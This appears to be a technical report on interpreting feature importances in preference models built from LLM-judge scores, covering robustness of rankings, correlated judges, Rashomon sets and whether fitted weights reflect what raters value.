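The runs show that the ranking doesn't depend on the exact smoothing parameter. But they don't support the stronger claim that the model has found patterns in preferences "rather than fitting to noise", since a chance pattern in the training set would appear in all 20 fits. Refitting the model to new samples of responses drawn from the data would test that claim.

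### Why harmlessness might rank low

The safety concern can be about the model or about the raters. If someone uses the GAM to train a chatbot or to choose between chatbots, a nearly flat harmlessness curve is a problem whatever caused it, because a harmful answer with good scores elsewhere would get a high prediction. Readers can check for this on the curve, which, unlike the p-value, shows how far the prediction falls when harmlessness drops from 4 to 0.

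The claim that raters care little about harm needs much more support. At least five explanations fit the low rank, and more than one may be true.

**Harmlessness scores may vary little.** The harmlessness rubric gives 3.0 to 3.9 to an answer with no identifiable safety concerns. To get a 4.0, the answer needs something more, such as educational elements that promote the user's wellbeing. If UltraFeedback contains few harmful answers, most scores will lie between 3 and 4 and mainly distinguish ordinary safe answers from unusually careful ones. Raters who hate harmful advice might not care about that difference. From 2.0 to 2.9, the rubric also penalises excessive apologies and long-winded refusals, so a score in that range may not mean that an answer is dangerous.

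**Overlap with other judges.** The truthfulness rubric gives its lowest scores to unsafe medical or legal misinformation, and the helpfulness rubric gives its lowest to answers that suggest harmful actions. The harmlessness rubric covers both kinds of answer, so its score may add little to a model that already has the other two, even if raters react strongly to such answers. Honesty, also in the bottom three, overlaps with truthfulness because both rubrics penalize fabricated citations.

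Raters may apply a veto, ignoring harmlessness among safe answers but rejecting any answer that is clearly harmful. A GAM represents this rule badly, but a strong veto should still produce a small p-value unless harmful answers are very rare. Suppose 8 of 1,600 answers are harmful and score three points lower on harmlessness than the safe answers, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. If every rater takes six points off a harmful answer and the noise variance is 3.1, as in the earlier post, a straight-line fit gives harmlessness a t-statistic of about 5.4 and an importance of 1.000. With only one harmful answer, the t-statistic is about 0.8 and the importance is 0.59.

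**The simulated labels.** Only three of the 14 personas (the parent, the ethicist and the privacy advocate) are described as putting safety, ethics or privacy first, and each response's baseline label comes from one randomly drawn persona. If only those three apply the veto, the average penalty for a harmful answer falls from 6 points to 1.3. With eight harmful answers, t is then about 1.2 and the importance 0.76. The low rank would then partly reflect the choice of personas. The language model may also simulate the personas poorly, since each consists of a short description and an instruction to follow its own taste.

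The raters may really not mind harm much, or may care about it less than they care about getting a clear and complete answer. The safety reading assumes this explanation when it draws conclusions about people from the model.

Some of these explanations can be checked with existing data. A histogram of the harmlessness scores would show how many answers are harmful. Predicting those scores from the other nine judges would measure the overlap. Sprejer and colleagues also trained separate models for individual personas, so comparing the harmlessness curves for the parent and the CEO would take little work. If the curve is flat even for the parent, whose description puts safety first, the cause is more likely to lie in the scores or the responses than in the personas' preferences. If it is steep for the parent and flat for the CEO, the two personas disagree about how much harmlessness matters,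 and the pooled ranking doesn't show it.

The same comparison would help with explanatory depth. The student persona wants step-by-step explanations and the CEO wants brevity, so their reactions to depth may cancel out in a model fitted to both.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To separate the remaining explanations, a researcher has to change harmfulness deliberately. The researcher could take 200 safe answers, half of them good and half poor in other respects, and write a second version of each that adds something harmful and leaves the rest alone. A private person's home address would work well, because it is harmful without being false. The researcher would then run the harmlessness judge on both versions and have the personas and a group of people rate them, with no rater seeing both versions of the same answer.

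| Explanation | Harmlessness scores | Personas' ratings | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little variation or overlap in the original data | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Veto rule | Fall | Fall to the same low level for good and poor answers | Same pattern |
| Simulated labels | Fall | Barely change | Fall |
| Real indifference | Fall | Barely change | Barely change |
| Judge that misses harm | Barely change | Fall | Fall |

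The other checks could easily miss the possibility in the last row. If the judge gives a 3.5 to an answer containing someone's home address, no model can learn from its scores that raters object. The first row combines two explanations, which the histogram and the overlap check can distinguish. One kind of harm isn't enough for a general conclusion, so the experiment should also include others, such as dangerous instructions and insults.

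Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps. They say that simulated labels may miss real preferences, that 14 personas may not represent actual users and that they haven't related the importances to the value of decisions based on them. They propose small human evaluations and leave causal analysis of the judges' contributions to future work. For the neural network, they suggest permutation importance, which would have suited the GAM better too because it measures the size of a contribution. In an undated funding request on Manifund, a grant-seeking site, a collaborator on the project still lists limited validation against human labels as a weakness and plans a human benchmark.

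Later work has begun to use interventions, though mainly to study judges. *VoirDire* (2026) changes features of the input that shouldn't affect a score, either by fixed rules or by having Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the text. It then relates each judge's sensitivity to these changes to its reliability and its weight in the combined score, using panels of 11 judges for numerical scores and 20 for binary labels and preferences. Such a test can show that a judge's score changes for the wrong reason. Testing whether raters mind harm would require changing the harm itself and collecting the raters' responses to that change.

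## Testing whether the ranking holds up

Even a ranking based on a sound measure can change when someone repeats the analysis. The repetition can change the random seed, the sample of responses, or the source of the responses and the raters, and each change tests something different. The 20 fits in the published study changed only the model's settings.

### Seeds, responses and raters

A new seed changes the random choices inside the algorithm. In a forest, averaging over more trees reduces the effect of these choices, so if two seeds give different rankings, the forest may need more trees. A spline GAM with fixed settings gives the same ranking for every seed.

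Agreement between seeds is weak evidence for a ranking. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 50 boosted-tree models in XGBoost with random sampling of rows and columns turned off. All 50 seeds gave the same ranking. When they kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs of inputs changed order in more than 10% of comparisons.

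Resampling the responses and refitting the model imitates collecting another dataset of the same kind. If the dataset has several answers to each prompt, the resampling should draw whole prompts, each with all its answers. Answers to the same prompt share a topic and a difficulty, so treating them as independent makes the intervals too narrow.

Resampling can't add kinds of answers or raters that the data lack, such as unsafe answers when all the collected ones are safe, or personas beyond the 14 that gave ratings. Suppose each of 14 raters has a different slope for conciseness, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between raters. Their average slope has a standard error of 0.5/√14 = 0.13 as an estimate for raters in general, however many responses they rate. Resampling 1,600 responses from the same 14 raters could give a standard error as low as 0.02. To make a claim about people in general,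 the analyst has to resample the raters too or, better, recruit new ones.

### Intervals for importances and ranks

Four steps give an interval for each judge's importance:

1. Draw a sample of the same size as the training set from its responses, with replacement.
2. Repeat the whole fit on this sample, including the search for smoothing or tree settings.
3. Compute every judge's importance on the responses that the draw left out, so that no response serves for both fitting and testing.
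4. Repeat this a few hundred times. The standard deviation of a judge's importance across the draws is its standard error, and the original estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% interval.

Ranks need more care. An obvious method is to record each judge's rank in every resample and report the middle 95%. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, found in simulations that such intervals can miss the true ranks too often. Their own method works from pairs:

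1. For every pair of judges, test whether A is more important than B, and whether B is more important than A. Ten judges need 90 tests.
2. Correct for the number of tests with Holm's procedure. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/90, the next with 0.05/89 and so on, and stop at the first one that is too large.
3. A judge's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of judges that are significantly more important. Its worst possible rank is the total number of judges minus the number that are significantly less important.

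The probability that every interval contains its judge's true rank is then at least 95%. People usually choose to discuss the top judge after seeing the ranking, and a guarantee for one judge chosen in advance wouldn't cover that. Covering all the judges jointly makes the intervals wider. In the simulations, they covered the true ranks almost 100% of the time when the target was 90%.

Neuhof and Benjamini mostly keep the model fixed and treat the responses used to compute the importances as the source of uncertainty. Each response has its own Shapley values, and a paired t-test compares two inputs across responses. This uncertainty alone can be large. For a model of bicycle rentals, samples of 50 observations gave one ranking 69.4% of the time and another 29.1%.

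The t-test isn't valid for refits on resamples of one dataset. It divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of refits, so with enough refits almost any difference becomes significant, even without new responses. The alternative is to divide the original difference between two judges by the standard deviation of that difference across the resamples.

In the example with truthfulness (T), logical consistency (L) and harmlessness (H), 1,600 responses give T a removal importance of 0.19, with a standard error of about 0.021, and H 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.019. The difference of 0.03 is about equal to its standard error, while both judges are far ahead of L. T and H therefore each get the rank interval 1–2, and L gets rank 3. A new sample of 1,600 responses would put H ahead of T about one time in seven, and the test would need roughly 7,000 responses to have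 even odds of separating them. For permutation importance, 1,600 responses are plenty to separate T (2.00) from H (0.32).

Testing the difference between two judges is better than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) explains why this is so when the values in a tree's leaves are uncertain. One input's highest attribution and another's lowest may occur under different leaf values, so the two may not be possible together. The paper recommends checking the margin between each pair of neighbours in the ranking.

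### Why accuracy cannot settle the weights

Resampling shows how much the best-fitting model varies. It doesn't show how many other models predict nearly as well while using the judges differently. As the earlier example showed, moving half of T's slope to L lowers R² only from 0.58 to 0.555. In general, moving an amount δ raises the squared error by

δ² · Var(T − L) = 2δ²(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two judges. Because δ is squared, small moves cost next to nothing, and moving a quarter of the slope leaves R² at 0.574. The cost also falls as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.99, L could take over all of T's slope and R² would still be 0.57.

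With 400 test responses, each R² has a standard error of about 0.03, so comparing the two values as separate estimates can't distinguish 0.58 from 0.555. Comparing the two models' errors response by response is more sensitive. The difference is then about 2.4 standard errors for the half-moved slope, but only 1.2 for the quarter-moved slope.

Psychologists encountered this problem long before anyone used language models as judges. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, proved that under very general conditions, equal weights can replace a regression's fitted weights with almost no loss of accuracy on the original sample. He also showed that equal weights are more robust. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a model "proper" if its weights are optimal for prediction and "improper" if they come from some other source.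 He reports that equal weights predict well.

The same thing happens in the example. When T, L and H are standardised and given equal weights, R² is 0.551, even though the raters ignore L completely.

With ten judges the effect is stronger. Suppose the scores are standardised, every pair correlates at 0.6, and the true weights are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The share of the explained variance that another set of weights keeps is the squared correlation between the two weighted sums. Equal weights keep 98%. For weights in exactly the reverse order, the covariance of the two sums is 0.4 × 220 + 0.6 × 55² = 1,903 and each sum has a variance of 0.4 × 385 + 0.6 × 55² = 1,969, so the share is

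(1,903 / 1,969)² = 0.93.

If the best model has an R² of 0.58, a model with equal weights gets 0.57 and one with the ranking reversed gets 0.54. That 0.04 loss is about as large as the gap between the GAM and the linear baseline in the study by Sprejer and colleagues. Accuracy is weak evidence for the ranking here because the judges' scores mostly rise and fall together, so any set of positive weights gives nearly the same total. If the scores were uncorrelated, equal weights would keep only 79% of the best model's R². Equal weights also do badly when some of the true weights are negative.

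Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) measure this in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They choose a family of models and a reference model, then collect every model in the family whose expected error is at most ε above the reference model's. They call this collection the Rashomon set. An input's model class reliance is the range from its lowest to its highest permutation importance within the set. They define importance as the error after shuffling the input divided by the error before, but using the difference between the two errors gives a similar range.

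In the example, their formula for linear models gives T a permutation importance of

2b_T(1 − 0.9b_L),

where b_T and b_L are the slopes. The table covers all linear models with an R² of at least 0.555.

| Judge | Best model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2.00 | 0.55 | 4.35 |
| L | 0 | −0.02 | 0.45 |
| H | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

T's value is lowest when the slopes for T and L are both very near 0.5, and highest when T's slope is very near 1.5 and L's is very near −0.5. L can rank above or below H. T stays ahead of L in all these models, but only just, because the order can reverse once the tolerance ε admits models with an R² below 0.552. Any report of the range therefore has to state ε.

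Part of the width of T's range comes from shuffling T without regard to L. Fisher and colleagues also define a version that uses conditional permutation, which narrows the range to between 0.19 and 0.57.

A range can support a firm conclusion if it is narrow or lies entirely at one end. Fisher and colleagues used one to study COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, without access to the model. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the main factors in its scores. The range is practical to calculate for linear models with a penalty, including GAMs with a fixed set of spline pieces. For a forest, an analyst can fit many versions with different settings and report the spread, though this may miss the extremes.

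### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from near-equal models. They define three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts A above B whenever the model gives A more importance.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair in order, with no ties.

Suppose one model gives A more importance than B and another gives B more than A. Then no ranking can be faithful, complete and stable. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say A above B. If it is also stable, it keeps that order for every model, so it isn't faithful to the model that gives B more importance.

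The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem's proof, but the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption. The theorem is therefore only as important as the disagreement between models. Its definition of stability is also very strict. A ranking counts as unstable if just one model in a thousand gives the opposite order, and the formal assumption doesn't require that model to be accurate.

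The assumption certainly holds when swapping two inputs, A and B, leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Every model that favours A then has an equally accurate counterpart that favours B, and a training procedure that treats inputs alike produces each order half the time. Another theorem in the paper is worded as if any positive correlation were enough, but its proof also relies on this symmetry.

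The experiments confirm that correlation alone isn't enough to make a ranking unstable. In breast tumour records, two size measurements correlate at 0.98 and have similar importance, and their order changed in 48% of comparisons between seeds. In lending data, applicants' age and the length of their credit history correlate at 0.86, but age is about three times as important, and the order was stable.

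Judges such as T and L are not symmetrical, because raters care about only one of the two. The paper's results conflict on how much two inputs' true coefficients must differ before their order becomes stable. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the order flipped in 40% of comparisons when the coefficients differed by 0.5. In a finer simulation at the same correlation, it never flipped when they differed by 0.2 or more. At a correlation of 0.99, it flipped 48% of the time even when they differed by 1.

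To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They compared mean absolute Shapley values for every pair of inputs whose correlation was above 0.5 or below -0.5. A dataset counted as unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which input had the larger value. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable.

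This figure doesn't apply directly to a panel of judges. A dataset counts as unstable if even one pair of inputs is unstable, and datasets with more inputs have many more pairs. Among datasets with at least 20 inputs, 93% were unstable, compared with 35% of those with fewer. A panel of ten judges falls in the second group, although its scores may be more strongly correlated than the inputs in most datasets.

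The paper calls 68% a conservative estimate because testing only 20 models can miss real instability, but it can also produce false alarms. A pair whose true rate of disagreement is only 5% still has about a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, and some datasets have thousands of pairs. The result also depends on how importance is measured. In the tumour data, 41% of all pairs were unstable by Shapley values and 91% by permutation importance. The survey used only boosted trees, which are especially prone to instability.

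### Twin judges in boosting and in forests

Because each boosted tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones, an early choice between two similar judges affects every later tree. Suppose raters care equally about judges A and B, so the label is A + B, and the two scores each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.9. For simplicity, assume each step fits a straight line to one judge instead of a tree.

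If A happens to predict slightly better in the sample, the first step fits A. Its slope is 1.9, because each extra point of A comes with 0.9 points of B on average. The remaining error is B − 0.9A, and the best slope for B is now 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. After two steps, A has ten times the slope of B. More steps would slowly narrow this gap, and so would smaller steps, but training often stops before the slopes are equal. With another seed or sample, B might be fitted first and get the larger slope.

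The effect is milder with real trees. Caraker and colleagues predict that when two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the favoured one will get 5.3 times as many splits as the other. In their simulations, it got 1.3 to 2.5 times as many, depending on tree depth.

A forest grows each tree independently from the original labels. If A and B are equally good, about half the trees split on A first and the other half on B. With 500 trees, A's share of the first splits would be 50%, give or take about two percentage points, so the averaged importances are nearly equal. Caraker and colleagues argue that the ratio of the two importances approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, though they didn't test this on forests. Adding trees removes only the forest's own randomness, so if A predicts slightly better in this sample, the forest may favour A with every seed.

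An even split of credit between judges A and B is not evidence that both matter. When B is almost a copy of A, the forest splits the credit in nearly the same way whether raters care about both or only about A. It can even rank inputs with no effect above the real causes, as in the simulation by Fröhlich and colleagues. A stable ranking isn't necessarily correct, since an alphabetical list of judges would also be stable.

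### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training M models with different seeds, averaging each input's mean absolute Shapley value, and reporting a tie when two averages are too close to separate. Let Δ be the average difference between two judges' importances and σ the standard deviation of that difference between models. To keep the chance of a wrong order at 5%, the number of models has to be about

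M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ².

For the two tumour measurements, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%.

For the tumour measurements, the paper reports flip rates of 45% for single models, 30% for averages of 25 and zero for averages of 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because only 50 models existed and any two averages of 50 would contain the same models.

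Averaging has drawbacks besides computing time. The averaged importances describe the training procedure and may not match those of the deployed model, so auditing that model requires its own importances. The average also reflects every peculiarity of the dataset, unless each model is trained on a new sample of responses. A tie means only that M models couldn't separate two judges, and with enough models, even a tiny difference would break the tie. It doesn't show that raters care equally about both qualities.

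### Reporting groups of judges

When the division of credit within a group is arbitrary, the group's total may still be well determined. For GAMs, Bosschieter and colleagues define the importance of a group G as the average size of its members' summed contributions:

I_G = (1/n) Σᵢ | Σ_{k∈G} fₖ(sᵢₖ) |.

The inner sum adds the heights of the group's curves for response i, and the outer sum averages the absolute values over all n responses. The calculation doesn't require refitting the model, so an analyst can define groups after training, including groups that overlap. A group's importance is never larger than the sum of its members' importances, and it is smaller when their contributions partly cancel.

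The table applies this to T and L in three of the near-equal models.

| Slopes of T and L | R² | T alone | L alone | T and L as a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.555 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.86 |

T's own importance triples between the second model and the third, while the group's rises by only a tenth.

Grouping inputs can also reveal a signal that individual rankings hide. Bosschieter and colleagues fitted an EBM to data from 1,396 visits by adolescents to predict symptoms of depression. The most important single input was emotional stability, a personality trait. The most important of nine groups was life events and trauma, although only five of its inputs were in the individual top 20. Many of those inputs were highly correlated, so each received only a small share of the importance.

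A group's importance doesn't show which of its judges matters. Grouping also affects the ranking, because adding another useful judge to a group can move it up. It is safest to define the groups from the judges' rubrics and correlations before looking at any importances. In a forest, a group's importance can be measured by shuffling its judges' scores together, so that each response gets the whole set from one other response.

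### Merging or dropping judges

Merging T and L into one averaged input removes the ambiguity and lowers R² by the same amount as giving them equal slopes. Dropping L does not lower R², while dropping T lowers it to 0.485.

The remaining judge's importance then includes whatever it shares with the removed judge. If a developer drops T because it is expensive to run, L becomes the most important judge, although raters still ignore logical consistency. A ranking made after such a change should list the removed judges and their correlations with those that remain.

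### Wording for a ranking with ties

Caraker and colleagues suggest describing correlated inputs with an unstable order as "interchangeable contributors". This goes too far for judges. Two judges may swap places between models even though raters care about only one of them. It is more accurate to say that the analysis doesn't settle their order. For the example, a report could read:

This ranking uses removal importance in a linear model of 1,600 responses, with an R² of 0.58. Truthfulness (0.19, 95% interval 0.15 to 0.23) and harmlessness (0.16, 0.12 to 0.20) share ranks 1 and 2 because the difference between them is within sampling error. Logical consistency ranks third, with an importance below 0.01. Its scores correlate at 0.9 with truthfulness scores, and a model that gives the two equal slopes still has an R² of 0.555. Removing both the truthfulness and logical consistency judges raises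 the squared error by 1.00 (0.89 to 1.11), much more than removing either one. The intervals account for new samples of similar responses rated by the same people, but not for other raters, other kinds of prompt or new versions of the judges.

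## From the model's weights to what raters value

Suppose an analyst has used a suitable measure, the ranking has survived resampling, and truthfulness comes first. The claim that raters value truthfulness most still needs four more inferences:

- The fitted function follows the labels closely enough for its weights to describe them.
- The judges' scores stand for the criteria that the raters themselves used.
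- The pooled weights describe individual raters as well as their average.
- The raters would apply the same weights to new responses, including ones that a developer has optimised to score well.

### Policy capturing

Psychologists have drawn such inferences for decades. In a method called policy capturing, a researcher gives a person many cases, each described by the same few cues, and records the person's judgement of each case. Regressing the judgements on the cues gives a weight for each cue. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace the method to Hammond's work on how clinicians use the information they have.

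*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) considers how clinicians turn laboratory results, biographical data, test scores and symptoms into a diagnosis. The abstract calls this "a quite complex idiosyncratic process". Hoffman called the regression "paramorphic", meaning that it can predict the judgements without copying the steps that led to them.

A linear model can predict a rater's judgments closely and still misrepresent how the rater makes them. Suppose a rater judges each answer only by the lower of its scores for truthfulness and depth. Both scores have a variance of 1, and they correlate at 0.8. The lower score equals the average of the two minus half the gap between them. The average has a variance of 0.9, and half the gap has a variance of only 0.036. A linear regression therefore gives each quality a slope of 0.5 and reaches an R² of 0.9/0.936 = 0.96.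 A reader would take the equal slopes to mean that the rater averages the two qualities.

A better-fitting equation sometimes shows that a simpler one was incomplete. Much of the early research used Paul Meehl's data on clinicians who judged mental disorder from personality-test profiles. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed these data and found that models that included the scatter of scores within a profile fitted better than the linear model. These models may still be paramorphic, meaning that they predict the clinicians' judgments without describing how the clinicians made them.

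Fitted weights can also reflect raters' mistakes. Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, fitted one linear model to clinicians' judgements and another to the patients' actual diagnoses. The clinicians gave signs of pathology far more weight than those signs deserved as predictors of the diagnosis. They presumably wanted to be right, so the extra weight was an error and not something they valued. A rater who overrates long answers because they look thorough may be making the same kind of error.

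### Stated and fitted weights

Another way to learn what people value is to ask them. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent comparison of the weights people state with the weights fitted to their choices. Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, with nine attributes per option, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The mean correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

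About half of the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without these participants, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did, which suggests that people know something about their own choices that others can't infer from seeing them.

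Only 40% of participants used the rule that a linear regression assumes, which weighs every attribute and adds up the results. The others simplified, for instance by considering only one attribute. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone used the linear rule, and Morris and colleagues argue that this probably misrepresented how well people know their own choices. When stated and fitted weights disagree, the error may be in the fitted model.

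These results and the earlier finding that people ignore range when they rate importance directly can both be true. People can describe their weights accurately for one set of options and still fail to adjust them for another, and Morris and colleagues didn't vary the range to test whether the stated weights changed with it. Participants in their study also saw the attributes listed, whereas someone who rates a chatbot's answer sees only the text.

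Even accurate stated weights may not have their intended effect when applied to judge scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines a criterion's gap Δ as the judge's average score for responses that meet the criterion minus its average for those that don't. A stated weight w acts as w × Δ. If a designer gives safety a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 1, but the judge's gaps are 0.3 and 0.9, the effective weights are 0.6 and 0.9, so clarity counts more than safety.

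The paper compared a benchmark's official importance weights with equal weights, using two judge models and five ways of combining scores. It measured the share of response groups ranked in exactly the right order. Compared with equal weights, the official weights raised this share in four of the ten settings, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in two. Weights learned from labelled data raised it in nine.

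This is weaker evidence against stated importance than it looks. The test's "right" order ranks responses by how many criteria they meet, so every criterion counts equally whatever its official importance, which puts the official weights at a disadvantage. The percentages are also consistent with a test set of 521 groups, in which case each of the four declines would amount to two to five groups. The result supports the warning that a stated weight's effect depends on the judge's scale, but it doesn't show that the official weights misstate what people care about.

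### Language models as raters

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, carried out policy capturing on 21 language models, using 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources. The regression predicts each model's choice between two responses from the same model's judgments of which response has more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or factual accuracy. The paper calls the models judges, but here the models are the raters, because the regression predicts their own choices.

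The weights were reproducible within each model. Cao and colleagues fitted them for 19 of the models, leaving out two whose attribute judgements depended heavily on the order of the responses. When they split each model's data in half, the corrected reliability of the weights ranged from 0.911 to 0.986. The weights of different models correlated at only 0.609 on average.

Fitting error could produce some of that difference. To test this, Cao and colleagues gave all 19 models the same weights in a simulation, generated choices from each model's real attribute judgements and refitted the weights. The recovered weights correlated at 0.944, so fitting error explains little of the drop to 0.609. The models also judge the responses' attributes differently, but when every regression used the majority judgement of each attribute, the weights still correlated at only 0.575. The fitted weights therefore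 describe stable patterns specific to each model's choices. They predicted about 82% of those choices, and the rest depend on interactions, noise or anything outside the 87 attributes.

Cao and colleagues then used the attribute judgements to predict reference labels from people, other AI systems or benchmarks. In this part of the study, the language models are judges in this report's sense, and whoever supplied the labels is the rater. Fitting new weights for each source raised average agreement with held-out labels from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 models improved. The mean gain fell to 3.99 points without one source, whose labels are unusually easy to predict because its pairs differ clearly in style. With 256 labels per source, fitting weights also beat fine-tuning on all four models compared. These results support using the weights for prediction.

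The results are less encouraging about what the weights mean. The table shows them for one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B. The last column compares each set of weights with the target weights, which were fitted to the reference labels with all 87 attributes. A value of 100 means the two sets are proportional.

| Method | Agreement with labels | Similarity to target weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own choices | 63.79% | 58.89 |
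| Prompt that names six important attributes | 66.83% | 54.20 |
| Fitted weights for the same six attributes | 68.58% | 57.30 |
| Fitted weights for all 87 attributes | 69.49% | 100 |

Naming six attributes in the prompt improved the model's agreement with the labels but moved its weights further from the target. For the other three models, the same kind of prompt improved agreement and moved the weights closer to the target. Six fitted weights achieved 84% of the gain from all 87, but they were no closer to the target than the model's original weights. Higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the model now weighs qualities as the raters do. The target is itself uncertain because it comes from a regression on many overlapping attributes.

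### From the fitted function to the labels

When a model leaves much of the variation in the labels unexplained, its weights describe only the part it predicts. Language models that score a response on several criteria and also give an overall verdict provide an extreme case. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measure how well the criterion scores predict the verdict, which they call schematic adherence. They fit a linear regression and another that adds squares and products of the scores, then take the higher R². This R² ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini.

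For DeepSeek-R1-32B, a ranking of the criteria would describe only a tenth of the variance in its verdicts, even though this should be an easy case because the same model produces both the scores and the verdicts. Someone who wrote the rubric would be badly wrong to assume that the overall verdict followed from it.

Both random variation and factors outside the rubric can lower R², but Feuer and colleagues attribute the unexplained part to factors outside the rubric. If a model gives different verdicts on the same response, no function of the criterion scores can predict the change. A low R² therefore shows that the scores don't account for the verdict, but it doesn't show why.

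Repeated labels can show how much of a preference model's unexplained variance is rater noise and how much is stable variance that the model misses. Suppose the model has an R² of 0.575 and the raters score the same responses twice. If their two sets of ratings correlate at 0.7, the highest possible R² is 0.7, and the model already explains 82% of the stable variance. If the ratings correlate at 0.95, the model misses 39% of it. A quality that no judge scores could then matter more than any quality in the ranking.

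Reading the model's worst errors is a quick way to look for a quality that raters value but no judge measures. The analyst can sort the responses by the label minus the prediction and read the 50 at each end. If the answers the model underrated are mostly funny or warm, the panel probably needs another judge.

### From the labels to the raters' criteria

A judge's score for truthfulness can differ from the rater's own impression of truthfulness. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, using data in which people rated responses on single criteria and overall. Under their rule, one response beats another only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that rater's own criterion scores, and in 28.8% of the same comparisons when it used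 the average scores of other raters.

The rule and the overall choices were the same both times, so the whole increase comes from whose scores were used. A single other rater's scores gave a similar gap, so averaging isn't the cause. The 0.6% may be too low, because people who have already chosen a favourite can adjust their criterion scores to match. But a preference model always uses someone else's scores, so the weight it gives truthfulness depends on both how much raters care about truth and how closely the judge's idea of truth matches theirs.

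Cao and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind among language models. Their regressions predicted 82.2% of a model's choices from its own attribute judgements, 73.9% when they substituted another model's judgements, and 79.9% when they substituted the weights instead. They warn that the two substitutions differ in size, so these figures don't show that attribute judgements matter more than weights.

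A judge can also receive weight as a proxy. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that scoring rules that don't measure the quality in question reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A judge that measures little besides length or layout could therefore help predict the labels, whatever quality its rubric names. As explained earlier, noise in the scores also shifts weight between judges.

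*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of a proxy. On the platform, 779 users submitted their own data, compared analyses by two AI agents and cast 2,038 votes. Users could also tick reasons for their choice, and they ticked "More complete" most often. A regression on nine measured features, controlling for which AI models were competing, found that analyses with longer running times were more likely to win. People probably don't enjoy waiting, and "Faster" was one of the reasons they could tick. Running time probably stands in for work that the other eight features don't capture. If running time were one of the judges in a preference model, its positive weight would accurately describe the votes but wouldn't show that raters value longer running times.

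The same study shows that simulated raters can choose differently from people. On 500 pairs, people chose the analysis with more figures 13.0% more often than three language models did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often. The language models tended to choose analyses with more tool calls and more generated files. Weights fitted to the language models' choices would have misrepresented what the users valued, even with perfect inputs.

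### From one rater to many

Sprejer and colleagues fitted separate models to each of their 14 simulated personas. The R² ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. A model fitted to GPT-4's original ratings in UltraFeedback reached 0.625.

They suggest that the spread between personas reflects how consistently each one rates more than what it prefers. That is possible, but R² alone can't show it. The child persona may rate erratically, or it may have steady tastes that none of the ten judges measures, such as a liking for jokes. Having each persona rate the same responses twice would distinguish the two, because only erratic ratings would differ between rounds.

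Nor does the higher R² for the persona mean, 0.695, show that the personas agree, because averaging hides disagreements along with random variation.

When raters disagree, the pooled weight depends on the mix of raters. Suppose each point of conciseness adds 1 to executives' ratings and subtracts 0.5 from students' ratings. If the two groups are equally common and rate the same kinds of responses, the pooled slope is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If students make up 80% of the raters, the slope is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, so the sign changes even though neither group's preferences have. The 14 personas count equally because someone wrote one description for each, but real users are unlikely to divide evenly among them.

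How raters use the scale also affects the pool. A rater who squeezes a 0 to 10 scale into 2 to 8 has slopes 40% smaller than an otherwise identical rater who uses the full scale. Sprejer and colleagues tested this habit by replacing some personas with altered versions. R² stayed above 0.50 when 30% of the personas had random noise added to their ratings. Compression did more damage, and R² fell below 0.40 when it affected half of the personas. Rescaling each rater's labels to the same mean and standard deviation before pooling removes most of this problem, but it also removes any real difference in how strongly raters feel.

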